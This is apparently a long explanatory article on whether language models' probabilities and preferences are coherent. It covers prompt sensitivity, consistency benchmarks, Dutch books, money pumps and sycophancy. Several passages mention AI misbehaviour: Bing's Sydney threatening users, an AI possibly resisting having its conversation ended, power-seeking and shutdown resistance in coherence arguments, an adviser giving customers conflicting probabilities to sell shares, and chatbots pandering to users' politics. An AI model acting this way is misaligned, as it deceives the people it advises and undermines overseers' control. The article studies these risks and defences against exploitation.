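Wording can change the estimate even when the question stays the same. When Yamin and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, a model's probabilities for the same case had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. Adding an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning typically moved them by 0.14 for GPT-5 at the high setting, 0.20 for DeepSeek and 0.27 for Llama. Changes this large can easily move an estimate across a threshold of 0.30. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports similar instability in four models' scores for patients' risk of hospitalisation. Clinically insignificant details changed the scores, and so did the style of the prompt, in ways that differed between models.

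Advice can also change even when the prompt states the probability and the model has nothing to estimate. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each asks whether someone should take a step such as starting a treatment, making an investment or pursuing a consumer claim. One version of the prompt might give a 60% chance of success, and another a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and saw only one version at a time.

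The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of comparisons switched between "yes" and "no". In 92% of the changes, mentioning failure moved the advice one step towards caution, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". The models also rated the proposed step as riskier in the failure version, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

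Random variation explains only a small part of this disagreement. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different versions.

The scenarios don't specify what the person wants, so they have no correct recommendation, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that either version gets better advice. One could also partly defend the models by arguing that a person who mentions failure is probably more worried about it. But the user may have copied the figure from a leaflet, in which case the leaflet's author has influenced the advice without adding any information.

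A simple remedy is to state both figures in the prompt, a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. This reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Instructing the model to work out the missing figure and use both reduced it only to 22.8%.

### Do more consistent models make better forecasts?

Users care most about whether advice is accurate, but finding out often takes years. Consistency is measurable immediately, so it would be a convenient substitute if it correlated with accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested for this correlation in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their software takes a forecasting question, writes related questions, asks the forecaster each one separately and measures how badly the answers conflict.

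Their measure is also an arbitrage profit, but the bets work differently from those of Andrews and Sarkar. The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices, which an opponent can move. An opponent who moves the price of an event from f to p gains ln(p / f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative gain is a loss.

Suppose the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation. The opponent moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The total gain is ln(p² / (a(1 − b))) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)) if it doesn't. Raising p increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. Solving for p gives

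V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If the answers are coherent, b equals 1 − a, so the two square roots are a and 1 − a, and V is zero. If both answers are 0.6, the opponent moves both prices to 0.5 and makes 0.041 whatever happens. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.10 and give a V of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so they are also off by 0.10, but their V is 0.057 because the logarithms make the measure stricter near 0 and 1.

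They used two sets of questions that all resolved in mid-2024, after the forecasters' training data ended. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. The forecasters used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models. Some were prompted to reason step by step.

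The table lists the ten checks. The correlations are between the forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores, so a positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last two columns give the share of tests that o1-mini, one of the reasoning models, failed.

| Check | Requirement | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, website | o1-mini failures, news |
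|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
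| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |

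Only one of these correlations is above 0.9. The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The check most people would try first, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, worked fairly well on the website questions, but on the news questions better consistency went with lower accuracy. The correlations also depend on how inconsistency is measured. For the expected-evidence check, which is closest to the doctors' problem, the correlation on the website questions was 0.20 with the arbitrage measure but 0.77 with a second measure, based on how far the answers are from what random sampling would produce.

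With all ten checks combined, the arbitrage measure's correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores, so consistency was a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than exam results. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models do better at everything. When they made a forecaster more consistent, it did not reliably become more accurate.

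Newer models show a similar tendency. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, found a rank correlation of 0.91. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 open models that, like Jev, return probabilities for a list of options. More coherent models again had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69 in absolute value. But among the 14 models most similar in design to those behind chatbots, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9 out of 100. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ a lot in consistency.

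Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions about events up to 2028. Anyone can measure a model's consistency on these questions now and compare it with the model's accuracy once the answers are known. This should be a better test of whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years, since the questions in the original study resolved within months.

All these correlations compare one model with another, which helps someone choosing an adviser. The doctors already have one and want to know whether to trust a particular answer. Potash's comparison of questions within each model is the relevant evidence for them. In all seven models, answers with larger conflicts tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

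### Why a conflict proves more than agreement

The two figures for the patient's probability of disease, 0.25 and 0.35, differ by 0.10, so at least one must be wrong by 0.05 or more. If the patient's record supports a probability of 0.30, both are wrong by 0.05. If it supports 0.60, they are wrong by 0.35 and 0.25. The conflict sets a minimum for the larger error but no maximum, and it doesn't show which figure is worse.

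The same reasoning applies to any set of answers. Because the right probabilities are coherent, at least one answer must be wrong by at least the arbitrage profit. For the adviser's four answers, that profit is 0.025.

When the answers agree, the guaranteed minimum error is zero, but the actual error can be large. If the adviser had given 0.25 for the disease and probabilities for its subtypes that added up to 0.25, the right probability for the disease could still be 0.60.

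Feng gives an extreme example of answers that are consistent but inaccurate. JevBench checks 50 rules in five groups, counts a test as passed if the answers are within 0.05 of satisfying the rule, and averages the groups' scores. For comparison, Feng included a program that ignores its input and gives every option equal probability, such as 0.5 for each answer to a yes/no question and 0.25 for each of four options. It scored 89.4, above all 21 real models, the best of which scored 83.9. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing.

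The program does so well because it always gives every option the same probability. Rewording a question, adding other questions to the request or removing an option leaves its probabilities equal, as the rules in four of the groups require. It loses points only in the fifth group, which tests whether probabilities add up correctly. For example, when two of four options merge into one, the merged option should get 0.5, but the program gives it a third because there are now three options. Paleka and colleagues similarly point out that answering 50% to every question passes their negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

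A developer could exploit this by flattening a model's probabilities, which would push its coherence score towards 89.4 without changing its first choices or accuracy. Feng therefore recommends reading the coherence score alongside the Brier score, which gets worse when a model's probabilities are flattened more than calibration requires.

Models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small Google model, on 200 medical exam questions, each written in five prompt styles. On 77 of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer every time. A doctor who reworded one of these questions to check the answer would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

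In Potash's data, a model's direct answer tended to be more accurate when it agreed with the rebuilt one, but it could still be wrong. When the two were within 0.1 of each other in log-odds, the direct answer was off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model. For probabilities near 50%, that is about 5 to 10 percentage points, which could put the doctors on the wrong side of their threshold.

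### Confidence that looks well calibrated

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou present a set of tests called CoherenceBench and find that confidence estimates can seem well calibrated and still break the rules of probability. Developers often report that a model's confidence is calibrated, but a user can't conclude from this alone that its probabilities are sound.

Matta and colleagues tested a version of Qwen, an open model, on questions with two steps, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" Someone who can answer this can also answer the easier version that names the director, so a coherent model should be at least as confident about the easier version. They asked the model each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. In 31% of cases, the model was less confident about the easier question. Some of these reversals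 could be due to chance, since 16 answers give only a rough estimate of confidence.

"Well calibrated" is a generous description of this model. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was typically about 0.25, which is poor by most standards but much better than the other two methods tested, token probabilities (0.70) and written confidence (0.78).

Those two methods broke the rule about easier questions far less often, but only because they gave a confidence near 1 to almost everything, and a model that is always certain can't be less certain about the easier question. In a different check, the model gave several rival answers to one question. Its written confidence in them should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5 on average because the model was nearly certain of each.

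Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways to improve calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but one of their experiments partly contradicts this. Asking a small Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also reduced the mismatch between the model's probability for a two-step question and the product of its probabilities for the steps, from 0.244 to 0.144. The model's sensitivity to paraphrases hardly changed. So better calibration sometimes comes with better coherence, but users can't assume it will.

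### Checking an adviser's numbers

A user who plans to act on a probability can test it by asking for the probability of the whole event, its complement and its parts. The first doctor would ask how likely the patient is to have the disease, how likely the patient is not to have it, and how likely each subtype is. If the system answers 0.68 for not having the disease, the doctor has three values for the probability of having it, which are 0.25 from the direct question, 0.32 from the complement and 0.35 from adding the subtypes.

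Each question should go into a new chat with the same patient record. A shared chat can hide the conflict without making the probabilities more accurate, as happened with Shah and colleagues' census estimates.

How the opposite question is worded also matters. In 42% of cases in Feng's tests, the probabilities for a question and its naturally phrased opposite added up to about 1. With clumsy negations such as "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", this fell to 7%. Those were small decision models, and chatbots probably cope better, but an awkward sentence may test a model's grasp of grammar more than its estimate. When a whole is split into parts, the parts must not overlap and must cover everything, if necessary with an "any other type" category. Otherwise, even a perfect adviser's probabilities for the parts might not add up to its probability for the whole.

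A gap between probabilities that should agree is a warning sign, but a single gap may be random variation. With the standard deviation of 0.10 that Yamin and colleagues measured, two answers to the same prompt would often differ by 0.10 or more. Asking each question several times and comparing the averages helps distinguish random variation from a persistent conflict. Whether the gap is random or persistent, one answer from such a model is too unreliable to decide a close call.

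The user should then check whether the answers fall on both sides of the threshold. If the treatment were worth giving at any probability above 0.10, the doctors could go ahead despite the conflict, unless the conflict was so large that they doubted all the answers. If the threshold were 0.30, they couldn't resolve the conflict by arithmetic. The average of 0.25 and 0.35 is exactly 0.30, while the smallest change that makes the four answers coherent gives 0.275, which would mean not treating. Potash also found no general rule for choosing between direct and rebuilt answers. The doctors would need information from outside the model, such as a diagnostic test or the frequency of the disease among similar patients.

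## How can someone exploit an AI whose probabilities conflict?

An automated insurer covers shipments against delay. It asks a language model how likely a delay is and charges that probability times the payout. For £100 of cover, it charges £40 for a policy that pays if the shipment arrives up to a week late (event A) and £38 for one that pays if it arrives more than a week late (event B). It charges £82 for a policy that pays for any delay (A or B). A and B can't both happen, so this policy should cost £78, the sum of the other two prices.

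Suppose the insurer also buys cover at these prices, as insurers do when they pass on some of their risk. A trader buys the first two policies for £78 in total and sells the insurer the third for £82. If the shipment is late, the trader collects £100 on one of the first two policies and pays out £100 on the third. If it arrives on time, no policy pays. The trader keeps £4 either way. If the third price had been £75, the trader would have reversed every deal and kept £3.

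This is a Dutch book, the kind of sure loss in de Finetti's theorem. In practice it needs four conditions:

1. The AI, or the software around it, acts on the stated probabilities.
2. It will take either side of a deal.
3. It does not notice that the deals form a package.
4. It keeps dealing at the same prices for long enough to make the trader's effort worthwhile.

The first condition holds automatically when software turns the model's number into a price. When the model makes the decision itself, the condition holds less exactly, though Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities often helped predict a model's choices. The third holds by design if each quote comes from a separate session. As for the fourth, Filbry and colleagues point out that an opponent can make any sure profit as large as they like by multiplying the stakes, so one big deal can replace many small ones. An insurer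 can prevent this by limiting the size of each policy and changing its prices after each sale.

The second condition is the easiest to remove. If the insurer adds a margin m to each price when it sells and subtracts m when it buys, the trader pays 78 + 2m, receives 82 − m, and makes 4 − 3m, so a margin of £1.34 eliminates the profit. In general, the smallest flat margin that protects the insurer equals the arbitrage profit per unit staked (here £0.0133 per £1 of cover), because the margin takes the same amount from every unit. For Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, the most coherent model would have needed an average margin of about 21p per £100 of cover. The least coherent would have needed about £20, which few honest customers would pay.

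### Choosing the question instead of betting

A margin doesn't prevent a simpler form of exploitation. A customer who wants cover against any delay can buy the two narrower policies and save £4. The insurer won't necessarily lose money, since £78 may be a fair price, but the customer has paid the lower of its two prices for the same risk.

The same thing can happen wherever a decision depends on an AI's probability. Whoever words the question, or divides it into parts, can choose which of the conflicting answers counts. For example, a bank might lend only if its AI puts the risk of default below 0.30. A broker could find out whether the AI's answers imply the lowest risk when it is asked about default over the whole loan, about repayment, or about default in each year, and then write every application that way.

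The broker can exploit even random variation by asking repeatedly and using the lowest risk estimate. If repeated answers follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of about 0.10 that Yamin and colleagues measured, the lowest of five will on average be about 0.12 below the mean, so an applicant whose risk averages 0.40 could get 0.28. Allowing only one attempt would prevent this. It wouldn't help against persistent incoherence, because a broker who knows which wording lowers the estimate needs only one attempt. To prevent that, the bank would have to set the wording itself.

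In the most basic case, the two questions describe the same event. If the model gives them different probabilities, an opponent can buy a bet on the event under the description with the lower probability and sell it under the other. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognise equivalent wordings. An opponent who can add text to the prompt may also be able to widen the conflict, since irrelevant remarks did this in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments.

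### Why a language model might quote such prices

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that conflicts like the insurer's follow from the way language models produce text. He imagines a casino game in which a model names the price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. Two of the events, A and B, exclude each other. The model's token probabilities are divided among three views, each of which is coherent:

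| View | Weight | Price for A | Price for B | Price for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Second | 0.3 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Third | 0.3 | $20 | $10 | $30 |

If the model always writes the likeliest price, it writes $30 for A and $40 for B, following the first view. It writes $30 for "A or B", because the second and third views both give that price and their combined weight is 0.6. An opponent sells it a ticket on A and a ticket on B for a total of $70, buys a ticket on "A or B" for $30, and makes $40 whatever happens. The weighted averages of the three views, $21, $25 and $46, would have been coherent. Choosing a price at random according to the weights makes things worse, because each answer can then come from a different view.

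Goldstein says this makes incoherence inevitable, which is too strong. His example requires the model to be unsure which number to write and to give no single view more than half the total weight. He argues that learning to predict varied text produces this kind of uncertainty, but concedes that a model without it may be conceivable. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its stock forecasts exactly, so its incoherence probably had other causes, such as miscounting. A model that reasons before it answers could also work out the average and write that.

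### From beliefs to preferences

A Dutch book exploits conflicting beliefs, while a money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) illustrates a money pump with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. But she prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean lets her trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

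None of this involves probabilities, so coherent forecasts wouldn't protect her. Conversely, the insurer can lose money even if it always prefers more money to less.

Goldstein argues that language models are open to money pumps too. Suppose a model's token probabilities put a weight of 0.4 on the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 on each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Asked to choose between A and B, the model picks A, because the rankings that put A above B have a total weight of 0.6. It also picks B over C and C over A, each with a weight of 0.6. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as can happen when people vote. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such mixtures may explain the cycles researchers see when they combine many of a model's choices.

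Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, build on this comparison with voting to propose a repair. They construct both kinds of exploit against language models, as Andrews describes, and warn that the weakness is becoming a serious safety concern as models take on tasks such as automated negotiation. Their repair is a "rationality layer" that processes the model's outputs before anyone acts on them. It samples the model's answers and derives one coherent set of probabilities from them. For preferences, it records which option wins each pairwise contest and applies a voting rule. The rule builds a ranking without cycles by repeatedly looking for a "maximum cut", the division of the options into two groups that splits up as many of the competing pairs as possible.

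Sampling should work well in Goldstein's casino, where the average of the model's answers is coherent. It helps less when a model makes the same mistake every time. The layer can still make the numbers coherent, but the samples won't reveal which number is wrong. The layer also has to detect related questions, which is difficult when different customers ask them in different words.

### Do AI systems choose in circles?

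In the tests so far, cycles seem less common than conflicting probabilities. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 a series of choices designed to detect cycles in people. The models generally chose consistently, and the exceptions were all versions trained to chat or follow instructions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing among risky investments rarely produced cycles, even when each menu was presented separately. It distinguishes avoiding cycles from the requirement that economically irrelevant features should not affect the choice.

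Other results are less favourable. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) look for cycles in which a model prefers an improved version of A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. They conclude that models have some way to go before they are fully coherent agents. Andrews cites a 2026 test by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the standard axioms of choice, but far fewer when models used more reasoning. Potash and Shah and colleagues, however, found no such benefit for probabilities.

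Andrews also discusses ways to put a monetary value on inconsistent choices. Suppose a shopping assistant spends £10 a day on tea and coffee. On Monday coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and it buys five coffees. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys five teas. Each day it could have bought the other day's drinks and had £5 left, so no stable preference explains both choices. The assistant paid £20 for drinks that would have cost £10 if it had bought each on the cheaper day. A money-pump index counts the £10 difference as the amount an opponent could in principle extract. On a related index, this assistant scores 0.5 and a fully consistent one scores 1. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on that index in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, better than people in comparable experiments, though the tests involved only two goods and few budgets.

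When AI agents bargain, they lose money in more obvious ways. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that people who use a weaker agent lose significant amounts to people with a stronger one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, finds that more capable agents are better at avoiding deals that leave them worse off than no deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted but often failed to use this information. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued.

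*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5. The seller's cost was $35 and the item was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Each knew its own figure and that some price would benefit both. The seller asked for $70, the buyer offered $32, the seller came down to $55, and the buyer accepted. The buyer would have lost $13.60 if a safeguard had not blocked the trade.

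That mistake was a bad price in a single deal, so it isn't evidence of conflicting probabilities or circular preferences. But it is relevant to the insurer's third condition, because an agent that accepts an obvious loss in one deal probably won't notice a loss that only appears when someone adds up three deals.

### Refusing, looking ahead and sticking to a plan

The candidate could refuse to pay the dean. Gustafsson replies that if the candidate prefers one contract to another, she must be willing to pay some amount, however small, to swap. Refusing every payment would mean not acting on her preferences. Refusing may still be a sensible practical defence for an AI, though the AI would miss some worthwhile trades.

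If she knows that the dean will offer three swaps, she can also reason backwards from the last one. She would pay to swap B for A at the end, so accepting B at the second step means ending up with A minus the bribe. She prefers C to that, so she takes C at the first step and then stops. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the money pump, but he has another that works despite foresight.

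In that version, the dean announces three offers in advance. She can pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If she declines, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she declines that, to swap A for C. She knows she would accept C at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than $20. She could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't.

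A resolute person would plan to decline all three offers and stick to the plan. Gustafsson rejects this because, at the last step, only A and C are still available and the person prefers C. In his view, options she can no longer reach shouldn't affect the choice. Defenders of resolute choice can answer that a person who sticks to the plan keeps the $20.

Goldstein suggests that a language model could be resolute, meaning that it sticks to a plan, within a single conversation. Its earlier choices are in the prompt, so it can make later ones fit them. But the next conversation begins without that record, so a model that produces each insurance quote in a new session has no earlier plan to follow.

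Gustafsson also requires the victim to know the whole scheme in advance, since losing to someone with more information isn't necessarily irrational. This requirement matters for judging whether the victim is rational, but the insurer's owner loses £4 whether or not the victim knew the scheme.

Clear real-world cases of money pumps are hard to find. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* discusses several possible explanations, including that the conditions are too specific and that each trade earns too little. Both obstacles are smaller for software, because an opponent can cheaply send thousands of questions to an AI that doesn't remember the previous ones.

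### Does avoiding sure losses require a utility function?

Some AI safety researchers extend these arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. They claim that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than some available alternative. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. The researchers argue that advanced AI will avoid the worse strategies, so it will maximise expected utility, and that agents that do this are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

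In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first step. The Dutch book argument restricts an agent's credences but not its preferences. The best-known theorem about preferences, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't show that an agent that violates them can be exploited.

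Thornley focuses on one of these axioms, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might do neither when choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

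Someone who has no preference between an egg and an album, even when a dollar is added to the egg, could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. They would lose a dollar, but their preferences don't require either swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone. He argues that the policy blocks every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. It also never makes an agent act against a preference, provided that the agent knows the coming trades, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility.

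Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments for completeness and two other axioms, and offers something close to a money-pump argument for the fourth. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness fails. The two are also partly answering different questions, since Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will do.

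Thornley's policy seems realistic for an AI that remembers its past choices. However, each refusal rules out some later options, so the AI may gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. A model that starts every chat afresh can't follow the policy, so it could make both swaps. The policy doesn't help the insurer either, because the insurer's problem is its credences, which the Dutch book argument does cover.

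### Could exploitability make AI safer?

Goldstein also doubts that language models will become expected-utility maximisers, because he thinks their architecture prevents it. He thinks people could take advantage of this if, by 2040, language models outperform humans at every task, control large resources and have developed goals that conflict with ours. People could keep offering them the same circle of trades until they had little left. Goldstein thinks this could work even on models that knew about the trick, since they would still choose according to their token probabilities.

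Goldstein acknowledges that a model might escape exploitation within a long conversation, where it can see its earlier choices. Short conversations might therefore be safer for people. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of chats with its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, after it threatened users in long ones. But Goldstein adds that goals formed during one conversation might not survive into the next, so an AI could have a reason to resist anyone who tried to end the conversation.

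This would be a fragile safeguard. An AI that keeps a record of its trades can carry its earlier choices from one session to the next, and one that knows about the trick could decline to trade or add a filter like the one Chadwick and colleagues propose. If the trick did work, anyone could use it, so a thief or a rival AI could take the resources first.

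## How could an AI mislead people by giving them conflicting probabilities?

An AI that gives conflicting probabilities can hurt the people who take its advice, as well as letting outsiders profit from it. Suppose a broker earns a commission on every purchase and uses an AI adviser to talk to its customers. A regulator is about to approve or reject a new drug. The adviser tells Clara, who is considering shares in the drug's maker, that the chance of approval is 0.8. It tells David, who is considering shares in a rival company, that the chance of rejection is 0.6. Both figures are plausible and both encourage a purchase, but they add up to 1.4 when they should add up to 1. Clara and David can't see this, because each hears only one figure.

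Suppose a share in the drug's maker will be worth £100 after approval and £50 after rejection, while a share in the rival will be worth £50 after approval and £100 after rejection. Both cost £75 today. By the adviser's figures, Clara's share is worth £90 on average and David's is worth £80, so they both buy. No single probability could have persuaded them both, because Clara should buy only if approval is more likely than rejection, and David only if it is less likely. Together they pay £150, plus two commissions to the broker, for shares that will be worth £150 whatever the regulator decides. This is a Dutch book spread over two people, so neither could have found it by adding up their own trades.

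### When a conflict becomes manipulation

The adviser could have produced the same two figures by mistake, like the models in the earlier tests. At least one figure must be wrong, so the figures mislead Clara, David or both, even if nobody intended it.

Giving conflicting probabilities becomes manipulation when the adviser chooses them for their effect on the listener. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system honest if its answers don't depend on how much it would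 like their consequences, though it can still make mistakes because of poor data.

We can test for this by changing what the adviser stands to gain while keeping the evidence the same. If the broker stopped earning commission on the rival's shares and the adviser's probability of rejection then fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the commission had been influencing the answer. If the probability stayed at 0.6, error would be the better explanation.

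The conditions under which software aims at an effect are less clear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites four: the system could have acted differently, it can recognise the outcome, it predicts that its action will cause the outcome, and it benefits from the outcome. A chatbot could easily have given another number, but it is hard to establish that it predicted a purchase. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that an AI can also learn manipulative behaviour that its designers never intended, for example by imitating manipulative text.

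### Different numbers for different people

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots answer the same question differently for people with different politics. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 play five characters, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist. Each character argued with ChatGPT-4o and with Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. At the end of each session, the researchers asked the chatbot identically worded questions for every character, such as how confident, from 0 to 100, "we" can be that the 2020 US elections were secure.

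Both chatbots' confidence in the election varied with the character's politics. ChatGPT answered even the two conservative characters differently, though GPT-4o struggled to tell their opening messages apart when the researchers asked it to classify them. The written answers varied in the same way. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" in about 60–70% of its replies to the most conservative character and in over 85% of its replies to centrists and liberals. Grok's figures were about 65% for the most conservative character and 75% for liberals.

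The chatbots did not adapt all their answers. ChatGPT always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, and Grok nearly always did. Written answers about the cause of global warming also hardly varied. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers when a question leaves room to hedge.

The researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper limit, because their characters expressed political views more clearly than most people do. The chatbots had also just read a long argument, so some of the change could be a response to its content. This is a weak justification for changing their probabilities about the 2020 election, since repeating familiar claims about it adds almost no evidence. The experiment shows that different people can get different probabilities, but not that either chatbot was trying to achieve anything.

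### Numbers that follow the asker's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the person asking seems to believe or want. Some shift can be reasonable, because a person's opinion may be evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how large the shift should be. Suppose the adviser starts with a probability of 0.5 for approval, and Clara mentions that she expects approval. If investors make this remark before 60% of approvals and 50% of rejections, it is 1.2 times as likely before an approval as before a rejection, and the probability should rise to 0.545. An adviser that answers 0.8 has moved by 1.39 in log-odds, but the remark justified a move of only 0.18. If it also moves too far toward David, who expects rejection, it can produce the conflicting figures without any interest in selling shares.

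Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured sycophancy using Bayes' rule as the standard. They asked a model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule calculates the last of these from the others, so the model's earlier answers determine what its final answer should be. The questions were about how a conversation would end and whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable. The researchers then repeated the final question with an added opinion, either from a named third party or from the user ("I believe...").

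In all six models in the main comparison, most of them small, the user's opinion moved the answer further than a third party's did. The difference in log-odds was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, or about 2 and 26 percentage points starting from 50%. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the shift also appeared when the opinion came from the third party, so the model was mainly deferring to opinions in general.

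The effect on the models' Bayesian error was much less clear. Before anyone gave an opinion, a model's answer was typically already 0.20 to 0.45 away from its own Bayesian target. The user's opinion changed this distance by between −0.03 and +0.06. Atwell and colleagues emphasise that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. The increase was inevitable, because raising an answer that is already too high moves it further from the target. The target also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so the comparison with a third party is more informative.

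Most people don't ask chatbots for probabilities, so Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, estimated them from ordinary replies. They wrote about 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Two AI judges read each reply and estimated how much someone who wrote it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. The judges' estimates were nearly coherent, because when they scored the same reply for a claim and for its negation, the sum differed from 1 by only 0.029 on average.

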